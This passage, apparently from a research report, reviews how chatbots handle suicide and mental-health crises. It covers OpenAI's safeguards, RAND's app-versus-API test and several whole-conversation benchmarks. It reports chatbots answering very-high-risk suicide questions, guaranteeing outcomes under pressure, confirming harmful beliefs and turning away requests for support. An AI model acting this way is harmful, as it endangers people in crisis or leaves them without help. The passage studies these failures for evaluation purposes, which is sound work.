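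The September changes, set out in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), depend on the software detecting distress. A reasoning model spends longer processing the context before it replies, and OpenAI says such models follow safety rules more consistently, but this helps only if the system passes the conversation to one. Parental alerts also require a teenager to have a linked account. They could alert a parent who had no idea anything was wrong, but they could also lead a teenager who wants privacy to use another chatbot.

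OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described an alert to a trusted contact as coming soon. The alert would be a form of escalation for adults who had named a contact before the crisis.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that a person could reveal a suicidal plan in one chat, then open another and ask a question that looked harmless on its own. Safety summaries address this gap. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model writes brief factual notes, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. The notes are a sensible compromise with the American Psychological Association's request for limited memory, because they can preserve a warning without preserving the whole history between the person and the chatbot. In OpenAI's tests, they scored 4.93 out of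 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger.

### How far to trust the reported improvements

In the October results, clinicians who compared 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% is not ChatGPT's failure rate for everyone who mentions suicide.

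OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard behind the percentages is less settled than it appears. If they approved of about half the replies, they would have agreed half the time by chance, and their agreement beyond chance would be only about 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bentley's clinicians, who used a detailed scoring guide, reached 0.77 on a similar scale. Some of the disagreement at OpenAI may therefore come from vague criteria, which a company can fix.

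OpenAI's claims about long conversations are harder to reconcile. In October 2025 it said that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of challenging long conversations. Seven months later it reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in another set, without giving the starting rate. A rate can rise by half only if it starts at two-thirds or lower, and by 50 percentage points only if it starts at half or lower. Either way, the model without the update failed at least a third of the time in the new test. The new scenarios may have been harder, but a figure such as 95% means little without details of the test.

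Outsiders can check whether ChatGPT offers a hotline or a break reminder, and they can run scripted conversations and score the replies. Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental-health company Spring Health, have published a free test of this kind, in which a language model's scores closely matched those of clinicians. But only OpenAI can measure how often its software misses a real person in danger, and only it knows how often an alert reaches someone in time. None of its published results show whether fewer users came to harm. To find that out, independent researchers would need access to the company's records and a way to follow up with consenting users.

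### Different rules at other companies

Protection also depends on which chatbot a person uses. OpenAI's parental controls are for teenagers aged 13 and over. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, and its own app has a filter that can show crisis resources when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide. In 2025, Google began letting children under 13 use Gemini through parent-managed accounts. In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, a much stricter measure than OpenAI's.

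A 15-year-old in distress could therefore find that one product bars them, another might alert their parents and a third has different controls. If they give a false date of birth, they may get the adult version of any of the three. Many of OpenAI's additions, including the parental alerts, also do not apply to other companies' apps that use its models.

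## The RAND test: the same models through apps and through developer access

In early 2026, researchers from RAND, Harvard, MIT and other institutions put the same questions about suicide to five chatbots through their consumer apps and through the API, the channel that developers use. On the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the chatbots gave a direct response 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time through the apps (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, October 2026).

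### Thirty questions, asked 1,000 times each

The researchers reused 30 questions from an earlier study. Some concern statistics and policy, others concern suicide attempts, and others ask for support. Thirteen clinicians (three psychiatrists and ten psychologists) had independently rated each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that a direct answer could do harm. Based on these ratings, the questions fall into five levels, from very low to very high risk. The ratings cover only the question itself, and the chatbot knows nothing about the person asking it.

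The models were GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. Each model received every question 100 times through its app and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 replies. Repetition matters because a single attempt could easily miss a reply that appears one time in ten.

To test the apps, the researchers used a program that typed each question into a web browser in a fresh session, with memory switched off where possible. They also collected 330 replies by hand and found nearly the same pattern. Through the API, they sent only the question, without standing instructions.

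Because the apps can add their own safeguards, the test compares whole consumer products with nearly bare models. It can show that the app makes a difference, but not which safeguard is responsible.

### How a program sorted the replies

Cantor and colleagues counted a reply as a direct response if it gave specific information or guidance that answered the question. Refusals, general safety messages and replies that only redirected the user to a crisis line counted as nondirect. GPT-4o mini, a language model, classified the replies. It was given the question, its risk level and the reply, but not the name of the chatbot or the channel used.

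To check the program, two trained people independently sorted 300 of the replies, and a third settled their disagreements. The program's classification matched theirs on 289, or 96.3%. After correcting for chance, the agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because an OpenAI program might score OpenAI's replies differently, the researchers also had a model from another company, Mistral, re-score 250 replies from GPT-5.3. The two programs gave the same result for 97.2% of them.

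The program was least accurate on high-risk questions, where it matched the human verdict on 54 of 60 replies. At very high risk it matched on 57 of 60. Errors this frequent can't plausibly explain the gaps between app and API, especially as the program didn't know which replies came from which. But they could distort the smallest percentages. If the program mistook 2% of the apps' nondirect replies to very-high-risk questions for direct ones, those mistakes would make up about two-fifths of the 4.6%.

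### Where the gap is widest

Across all 30 questions, 77.4% of replies through the API were direct, compared with 62.2% through the apps. The gap is negligible at the two lowest risk levels, widest at high risk and somewhat narrower at very high risk:

| Risk level | Number of questions | Direct responses, API | Direct responses, apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Low | 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% |
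| Medium | 10 | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| High | 5 | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high | 6 | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The models' training evidently provides some protection by itself, since three-quarters of the API replies to very-high-risk questions were not direct. It provided much less protection on high-risk questions, where four in five API replies were direct.

The averages hide large differences between questions. Three of the six very-high-risk questions got no direct response from any model in 1,500 attempts through the API, while the other three got one about half the time. Through the apps, 83 of the 138 direct responses at this level came from Gemini's replies to a single question. Most of the direct responses came from a few failures that recurred almost every time, so a different set of six questions could have given quite different percentages.

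The chatbots also differ a great deal from one another:

| Chatbot | High risk, API | High risk, app | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 40.6% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude | 95.4% | 60.6% | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini | 64.8% | 85.2% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok | 98.8% | 17.6% | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama | 80.0% | 37.8% | 16.7% | 0.2% |

Gemini is a partial exception to the general finding. Over all 30 questions, it gave more direct responses through its app (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%). The difference came from medium-risk and high-risk questions, while at very high risk the two channels were about equal. The researchers found that Google's default API filter was not responsible, but they could not identify the cause. ChatGPT is also an exception, but only at very high risk, where its app gave 35 direct responses in 600 attempts and the API gave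 one. The large gap at that level therefore comes from Claude, Grok and Llama.

Research on other subjects makes these exceptions less surprising. An app usually changes a model's replies, but it does not always make them more cautious. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) sent 100 statements on sensitive topics such as religion, politics and crime to Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the web apps were consistently more restrictive. But its human judges saw only a small difference. They rated Gemini's app as more restrictive for six statements and its API as more restrictive for four. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15 through the API and an average of about 36 through the app, while Grok 4.1 Fast gave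 it 75 through the API and mostly zeros through the app.

### From percentages to odds

The paper summarises the gap as an odds ratio of 0.09, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages at first sight. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For very-high-risk questions:

- Through the API, the odds of a direct response were 24.8 ÷ 75.2 = 0.33, or about one direct response for every three others.
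- Through the apps, they were 4.6 ÷ 95.4 = 0.048, or about one for every 21 others.
- The ratio of the two is about 6.8.

The odds of a direct response were 6.8 times as high through the API, but a direct response was only 5.4 times as likely (24.8% versus 4.6%).

The paper's odds ratio of 0.09 compares apps with the API, which is equivalent to about 11 for the API compared with apps. That figure also covers all 30 questions, but the crude odds ratio for the same questions, calculated from 77.4% and 62.2%, is only about 2.1.

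The adjusted odds ratio is larger than the crude one because the paper's statistical model compares replies to the same question from the same chatbot, whereas the crude ratio pools all the questions. The gap doesn't come from an imbalance between the channels, since every chatbot received every question equally often through both. Suppose one question gets a direct response 99% of the time through the API and 90% through the app, and for another the rates are 50% and 8.3%. The odds ratio is 11 for each question, but when the questions are pooled, the rates become 74.5% and 49.2% and the odds ratio falls to 3. The RAND questions range from ones that nearly always get an answer to ones that hardly ever do, so pooling shrinks their odds ratio in the same way.

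The adjusted figure assumes that switching from API to app has the same effect on every chatbot. This is plainly untrue of Gemini, and the paper includes a further model to allow for it. The figure's margin of error (0.08 to 0.10) is also too narrow for generalising to other questions, because asking one question 100 times shows how consistently a model handles that question but little about how it would handle a different one. For most purposes, the plain percentages at each risk level are more useful.

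### When a direct response is the right one

Cantor and colleagues did not grade how harmful the replies were, and they warn that directness is only a rough guide to safety. A direct reply can be a good one, such as when a student asks for a national statistic and gets it, or when someone asks for help with suicidal thoughts and receives advice and a crisis-line number. A chatbot could therefore score higher on directness by becoming more helpful. The paper's main safety concern is a group of 11 questions about suicide attempts, on which 47.7% of replies were direct through the API and 23.9% through the apps.

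Of the direct responses to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 67.5% also mentioned a crisis service or a mental-health professional (73.9% through the apps and 64.4% through the API). Such a referral doesn't cancel out dangerous information in the same reply, but it may still help someone who asked out of distress. Direct responses with no referral made up about 18% of all API replies to these questions and 6% of app replies.

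A chatbot can also fail users by refusing to answer. Four of the questions rated low or medium risk were requests for support. The models answered them directly in 99.7% of attempts through the API but only 85.8% through the apps. Most of the difference came from Grok's app, which gave no direct response to two of these requests in 200 attempts. Some of those replies may have pointed to a crisis service, but someone who found it hard to ask for help and got a stock message may not ask again.

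*An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that speaking to young people about suicide does not increase the risk of attempts and may help prevent them. Caution about discussing suicide sometimes rests on a fear that it will put the idea into someone's head. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content. The review suggests that chatbots may have become so cautious that they miss chances to help.

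A good chatbot would answer nearly all questions at the two lowest levels. At medium risk it would usually answer, but also acknowledge that the person might be struggling and say where to find help. At very high risk it would always withhold the information but keep talking to the person, ask whether they are safe and encourage them to contact someone. The high-risk level is the hardest, because a researcher or a worried relative may have a good reason to ask, and the chatbot can't tell them apart from someone in danger.

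In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), Ryan McBain, who led the team's earlier study, proposed that chatbots might answer adults' questions up to high risk and minors' questions only up to medium risk, and never answer very-high-risk ones. McBain thought it more important that experts agree on a process for making these decisions, and that a body such as the American Medical Association endorse the result or lawmakers adopt it.

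The apps for Claude and Llama met this standard on very-high-risk questions or missed it by one reply. None of the five apps met the standard for minors. Grok's app came closest, with direct responses to 17.6% of high-risk questions, but it was also the only one that turned away requests for support.

Models can recognise good replies better than these results might suggest. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that two of three models judged the appropriateness of other people's replies to suicidal statements nearly as well as mental-health professionals, and sometimes better. Judging a reply in a written test is easier than producing one for a stranger, but the finding suggests that developers could build on this ability.

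### Newer models answer more at both ends

For an earlier study, the team put the same 30 questions to older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October 2024. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that two members of the team sorted all 9,000 replies themselves. None of the chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question. Their replies to questions between the lowest and highest risk levels were inconsistent. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

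404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* explains that the researchers reached the models through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which are forms of developer access. The fair comparison is therefore with the API results of 2026. The news coverage referred to "ChatGPT", which could suggest that the researchers had tested the consumer app.

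On that comparison, the newer models refuse far fewer harmless questions. Gemini's direct responses to very-low-risk questions rose from 25% to 100%, and ChatGPT's to low-risk questions rose from 73% to 100%. But two of the three also gave more direct responses to very-high-risk questions, with Claude rising from zero to 48% and Gemini from zero to 16%. The switch from human to automated sorting can't explain changes this large. The companies may have trained their models to refuse less often without limiting the change to harmless questions.

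GPT-5.3's results show that this trade-off is avoidable. Through the API, it answered every low-risk and very-low-risk question and gave only one direct response in 600 attempts at very-high-risk questions. The researchers accessed it through Microsoft's cloud service, where a filter might have helped. But a blanket filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Grok, accessed through the same service, gave direct responses to 43% of the same very-high-risk questions.

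### Games and other companies' products

Developers use APIs to build mental-health services, educational tools for children and video games for teenagers. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a character in a game about suicidal thoughts. If the character runs on a language model and the studio has added no crisis handling, the child gets whatever the model produces. The child may not know that the character uses the same model as a well-known chatbot, and a parent who has tried the chatbot's app could be wrongly reassured.

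The test can't show how often this happens. The researchers sent no developer instructions, whereas most finished products have some, and they expect those products to fall between the API and app results. That is a reasonable guess for developers who add sensible safety rules, but instructions can also make a model less safe. A studio that tells a character never to break out of its role might get worse replies than the model would give without instructions.

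The gap is partly intentional, because companies offer developer access so that others can adapt a model to their needs. A service that trains crisis counsellors, for example, may need frank answers that would be wrong in a children's game. But the studio making the game then has to supply the safeguards that OpenAI or Google supplies in its own app. Cantor and colleagues list screening for signs of crisis, rules for refusing high-risk requests, and escalation to crisis services or human support. They question whether smaller developers have the money or clinical knowledge to do this well. A developer's choice of model also matters, since the API results at very high risk ranged from almost zero to nearly half.

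Developers can't easily find out what they need to replace. According to Cantor and colleagues, Anthropic and xAI publish the standing instructions for their own chat apps, while OpenAI and Meta do not. The published instructions don't include filters and other protections, and companies can change an app without notice. Scarso and colleagues found that the average credibility score from Grok's web app rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks in late 2025, with no documented change of version, while the API score stayed at about 25.

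Cantor and colleagues propose that companies give researchers a stable way to test consumer apps, and that safety claims name the model, its version and how it was accessed. A clinician or professional body that wants to assess a third-party product would have to test that product itself. It would also need to test conversations longer than one message. The RAND researchers began a new conversation for every question, but a teenager may have been talking to a game character for weeks before mentioning suicide.

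## Tests of crisis handling over whole conversations

People in danger often don't say so at first. Someone may start by complaining about poor sleep, mention an argument with a partner, and only ten messages later admit to being afraid to go home or seeing no point in going on. Dangers also overlap, as when a person describing domestic violence is having suicidal thoughts, or someone who self-harms is drinking to cope. A chatbot could reply acceptably to each message and still fail the person by never connecting what they said in different messages. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, also point out that a reply that is safe once may become unsafe if the chatbot keeps giving it while the danger goes unaddressed.

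Tests that start a new conversation for each question, as RAND's did, can't detect any of this. Several research teams have therefore begun to score whole conversations, usually with one language model playing a distressed user and another judging the chatbot's replies.

### Hints in a single message

Chatbots handle hints of a crisis worse than open statements, even in single messages. For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent five models 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of mental-health text. Each model received each message three times, with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience of mental illness.

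The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These averages understate how often the models reply harmfully to people in crisis, because 60% of the messages showed no sign of crisis. On messages about self-harm, the rate was 17.5% for Grok, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9% for GPT-4o mini, and below 2% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 nano.

All five models had trouble when users asked for risky information without saying why they wanted it. They tended to answer factually, even though models could correctly label the same messages as signs of a crisis. Grok and Llama often began with a short warning and then gave the harmful details anyway. GPT-4o mini often apologized, said it couldn't help and advised the user to see a professional, which the judge usually rated as only partly appropriate.

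GPT-4o mini rated its own replies along with the others, but gave itself the lowest average score of the five, so there is no sign that it favoured itself.

### Noticing danger without asking about it

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026), the broadest test of whole conversations, compared 33 models from 14 providers. It tested many of the models with more than one set of instructions or reasoning setting, for a total of 125 configurations.

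Each configuration talks to the same 200 fictional patients. Of these, 160 face at least one of four dangers (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse), 36 face all four, and 40 face none. The researchers based the patients partly on accounts from people who had faced such dangers, and varied details such as past trauma, sources of support and willingness to disclose. GPT-4o plays the patient for up to 20 turns and reveals any danger gradually.

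A second copy of GPT-4o judges the transcript on 47 items. Some concern recognition, or whether the chatbot spotted the danger and interpreted it correctly. Others concern exploration, such as whether it asked what triggers the problem, what protects the person and whether they are safe now. The rest cover therapeutic conduct, including empathy, accurate psychological information, cultural sensitivity and respect for boundaries. Most items score 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no, and the researchers convert the results to a scale from 0 to 100.

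| Score | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of risk | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Exploration of risk | 79.9 | 22.1 | 93.1 |
| Recognition and exploration combined | 89.7 | 52.4 | 96.1 |
| Supportive conversation | 99.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

Nearly every model noticed the danger and responded kindly, but the models differed in how well they asked about it. The combined score partly hides this difference because it is roughly the average of the two parts, and almost every model gets full marks for recognition.

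The 44-point gap between the best and worst combined scores is also misleading, because it comes mostly from one small IBM model, Granite 4.0 H Micro, which took the bottom two places. Without it, the lowest score is 81.3 and the gap is 15 points. At the top, Claude Fable 5 (96.1) and GPT-5.5 (96.0) scored almost the same.

Telling models to act as a warm source of emotional support lowered the combined score in 37 of 61 comparisons, although it raised Granite's by 18 points. The scoring rewards models for asking about risk, but the instructions did not authorise them to do so unprompted, which makes the overall result less surprising. Instructions that tell a model what to ask might work better. More reasoning didn't help on average either, and lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons. This gives little reason to expect that OpenAI's practice of sending sensitive conversations to reasoning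 models will, by itself, make ChatGPT better at asking about risk.

Questions that a conversation never reached didn't count against the chatbot. This is fair when the patient has four problems and the chatbot has 20 turns, but it means a chatbot could score well without reaching a safety plan.

### Checking the judge against clinicians

To calibrate the AI judge, six clinicians rated 151 K-Bench conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each one. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer to an item 89.4% of the time, and the judge matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the scoring guide more consistently than individual clinicians did.

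The two percentages are not comparable, however, because a consensus removes many individual mistakes. Suppose every item has two possible answers and each clinician independently gives the right one 94.4% of the time. Two clinicians will then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.944² + 0.056² = 89.4% of cases. On these assumptions, a judge that is right 94.2% of the time is about as accurate as one clinician, which is still useful because the program can score thousands of conversations.

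The clinicians agreed least about how serious the danger was. For suicide risk, pairs of clinicians chose the same level (none, low, high or imminent) only 65.7% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. This disagreement limits how precisely any test can measure a chatbot's assessment of urgency.

### From a simulated user to a rating

VERA-MH, the free test from Spring Health mentioned earlier, covers only suicide risk. Belli and colleagues describe how it works:

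1. Clinicians approve 100 fictional users who differ in age, money worries, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and willingness to disclose. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at no risk.
2. A language model plays each user in two separate conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. Its instructions tell it to write as that person would and to leave if the chatbot stops being useful.
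3. Another model reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. These cover whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. Within each area, the judge looks for the most serious failings first. The first failing it finds determines whether the rating is "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal", and if it finds none, the rating is "best practice".
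4. The software adds up the ratings for each area. If 180 conversations involve risk and the chatbot fails to ask about it in 90 of them, the result for that area is 50% high potential for harm. There is no overall score.

With this design, developers can see exactly what to fix. But one answer can move a rating from best to worst, so small differences of opinion can have large effects. In the human validation, published in June 2026, the most common disagreement was between one clinician who chose "best practice" and another who chose "high potential for harm".

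For that validation, Bentley and colleagues used an earlier version with ten fictional users. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians rated each one, giving 270 ratings in each area. The clinicians faulted the chatbot for missing signs of risk in only four ratings (1.5%), but for not asking clearly whether the user was suicidal or safe in 144 (53.3%). In 41 (15.2%), they said that it had failed to name a specific crisis service available around the clock.

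K-Bench and VERA-MH used different fictional patients, clinicians and scoring guides, yet both found that chatbots notice danger much more reliably than they ask about it. A chatbot that doesn't ask cannot tell how serious the danger is, so it is likely to offer everyone the same phone number. If it does ask and the person says they have a plan, someone has to act, but Vowels and colleagues note that general-purpose chatbots usually can't verify where a user is, contact a local service or confirm that help arrived.

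The AI judges in the VERA-MH study caught only 77% to 85% of the failings that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. A good rating from one of these judges therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular conversation was safe.

### Promises under pressure

A chatbot can also fail by saying too much, for example by making promises it can't keep. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, January 2026) tested how long three models would avoid this. Fifty virtual patients talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. In one version, the patients followed a script that slowly increased the pressure. In the other, they adapted to each reply and pushed wherever the chatbot had started to give way. Each conversation ended at the first breach, such as guaranteeing that the patient would be fine, agreeing to act as their therapist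 or endorsing a harmful belief.

Breaches occurred in 87.3% of the scripted conversations, at turn 9.21 on average, and in 88% of the adaptive ones, at turn 4.64 on average. About half of the breaches were absolute reassurances, which can reinforce the cycle of reassurance-seeking described earlier.

A high total doesn't by itself show that a chatbot's boundaries wear down. A chatbot with a constant 10% chance of a breach on every turn would have one in 88% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.9²⁰), at about turn 7 on average. Breaches in the scripted conversations came somewhat later, which fits gradual erosion, but the hardest demands also came at the end of the script. GPT-5.2 wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients, planned the adaptive pressure and judged the replies, and the researchers checked the logs for only 20 of the patients. The study shows that a persistent user can usually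 get an unsafe promise from these models, but it doesn't show how often real users do.

A larger study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), also found that risk grew as conversations went on. It covered 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine models. The simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. Concerning behaviour increased fastest with users who had mania or psychosis. These users were also instructed to provoke failures, so some of the increase may reflect growing pressure rather than length. But mentally healthy users with the same aims drew much less concerning behaviour, so the chatbots did not simply give way to everyone.

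The two studies differ on reassurance. Reassurance was the most common failure in the first, but Weilnhammer and colleagues found the least concerning behaviour with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder or mainly wanted reassurance. The scoring probably explains much of this difference, since a single guarantee counted as a breach in the first study, while Weilnhammer and colleagues rated how concerning the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

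### Companion chatbots when a plan appears

Most of these tests use developer access to the models. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead used the public interfaces. They included companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship, romance or role-play. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

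Six fictional users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, talked to each product at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide without a plan, and having a plan. There were 960 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5.4 marked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user, confirming a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care. The table shows how often a conversation contained five or more such marks:

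| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The "Therapist" character had the highest rate, which supports the American Psychological Association's complaint about bots that pose as clinicians. Even the two safest products received at least one harmful mark in nearly half their conversations.

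The products also reacted differently when the user had a plan. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful marks per conversation rose from 6 to 18. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the crisis in 62% to 88% of conversations at the earlier stage, but in only 17% to 28% when the user had a plan.

Recognising the crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised it in 85% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. The companion chatbots often listened without judgement, but were far less likely than the general-purpose ones to refer the user to crisis help (5.4% compared with 82.9%).

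The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but this did not test whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly to the conversations. Only four of the six accepted the initial definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion chatbots when the user had a plan, and the researchers revised the definitions after this feedback. Liao and colleagues also warn that their judge may react more strongly to explicit talk of a plan. These problems could change the size of the differences between stages, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and more than 90%.

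### Which systems come out safest

The tests cover different models, so no single ranking is possible. VERA-MH is missing from this table because it gives no overall score:

| Test | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, single messages | GPT-5 nano | Grok 4 Fast |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, vulnerable users | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| Vowels and colleagues, recognition and exploration | Claude Fable 5 | Granite 4.0 H Micro |
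| Cheng, Kang and colleagues, scripted pressure | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Liao and colleagues, public products | Claude Sonnet 5 | Character.AI "Therapist" |

Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually rank near the top, and Grok often ranks near the bottom. But in the test of promises, Grok 3 had the fewest breaches under scripted pressure and DeepSeek had the most, even though another DeepSeek model was among the best on single messages. A chatbot that is good at withholding dangerous information can still give in to pleas for a guarantee. Grok also does respectably on K-Bench, where version 4.20 had a combined score of 91.1. K-Bench's patients mostly disclose danger, while users in several of the other tests press the chatbot to go along with it.

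Claude's results also depend on the kind of test. Through developer access, it directly answered nearly half of the most dangerous questions in RAND's single-question test, but Claude models do very well in tests of whole conversations. The tests used different versions of Claude, but a longer conversation also gives a model more evidence that the person is in distress.

Newer models are generally better, but progress is uneven. Weilnhammer and colleagues found less concerning behaviour in newer versions from every company they could compare except xAI, which makes Grok. On K-Bench, the best combined score rises from 85.3 for GPT-4o mini to 95.2 for GPT-5.2, then levels off at 96.0 for GPT-5.5 and 95.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok falls from 91.1 for version 4.20 to 88.8 for version 4.5.

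### How realistic the simulated users are

K-Bench compared its simulated patients' language with that of real people talking to Amanda, a mental-health chatbot, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison can't show whether a simulated patient hints at suicidal thoughts as a real one would.

Clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated the realism of the simulated users' communication style at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and some complained of repetition. The developers have since changed how the users' memory of earlier messages works, which seems to have reduced the repetition. The users' openness about their suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' intentions in only 36.5% of ratings. Reluctant users are the hardest to help, and a test that doesn't reliably include them may overstate a chatbot's ability to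 pick up hints. The simulated users in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues were rated more realistic, at 4.15 out of 5.

A bigger limitation is the length of the tests. Each conversation ends after 10 to 30 turns and starts with no memory of earlier ones, whereas the Raine lawsuit alleges months of use. The tests can show whether a chatbot follows up on a hint, but they show very little about what happens after weeks of growing attachment.

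### Who agrees, who pays and what changes

How well clinicians agree depends heavily on what they are judging. The VERA-MH clinicians, who had training and a detailed guide, reached 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Between Help and Harm*, experts sorting messages into types of crisis reached 0.55 on a similar scale. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. In a study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the 27 clinicians who rated how concerning replies were agreed even less, with a correlation of 0.41 between two people rating the same reply.

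Narrow questions make agreement easier, but agreement doesn't show that they are the right questions. All the VERA-MH clinicians also worked for Spring Health, so they may have shared habits that clinicians elsewhere would dispute.

An AI judge might favour models from its own company. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude both to play the users and to judge the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour. When GPT-5 played both roles, Claude scored 1.9. The researchers say this rules out favouritism because the next-best model, GPT-5, had scored 3.02, but that score came from the Claude-run test, so the comparison isn't fair. An OpenAI model that scored the original conversations largely agreed with Claude's judgements (a correlation of 0.91), which is better evidence against favouritism.

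Commercial interests are harder to check. Kivira Health paid for K-Bench's engineering, and Kivira's chief technology officer co-led the study with his wife, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton. The lead software engineer later joined OpenAI, whose models top K-Bench's overall ranking. According to the paper, he had finished his work on the test by then, and OpenAI had no part in it. Spring Health sells mental-health care and could benefit if its test became the industry standard. One lead researcher on the 810-conversation study works for Microsoft AI, and the study did not test Microsoft's Copilot. None of this shows that the results are biased, but it makes independent checks more important.

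K-Bench keeps its patients, transcripts and judging instructions secret so that companies can't train their models to pass, but this also prevents outsiders from checking much of the test. Anyone can inspect VERA-MH, including a developer who wants to tune a chatbot to its 100 fictional users. An independent reviewer with confidential access to K-Bench's materials could check them without revealing them to companies.

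Results also go out of date. Companion chatbots can change without a public version number, and a company may alter the model that acts as the judge, which could change a chatbot's score even if the chatbot stayed the same. A professional body relying on such tests would have to repeat them after every significant update. Cost need not prevent this, since Belli and colleagues estimate that a full VERA-MH run costs about $220 per provider.

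## Chatbots built for mental health, with crisis detection and human review

The failures described so far come mostly from general-purpose and companion chatbots. A company building a mental-health chatbot can train the model on therapy conversations, run a separate crisis detector on users' messages, and employ clinicians to contact people at risk. It can also test its safeguards on real conversations, which avoids the doubts about testing with simulated users. If these precautions work, crisis handling is a matter of design and staffing, and professional bodies could tell companies what to build.

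### The two layers in Ash

Ash is a smartphone app from Slingshot AI, a New York company that has raised $93 million, according to OPEN MINDS's *Slingshot AI Launches Ash, An AI Platform Designed For Therapy*. Its withdrawal from the market prompted the survey of former users described earlier. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how Ash handles suicidal thoughts and self-injury. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

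The first layer is the conversational model. Slingshot trained it on psychotherapy records stripped of identifying details, then on examples that experts had annotated. When the model detects a risk, it gives the user the 988 crisis line or a local equivalent.

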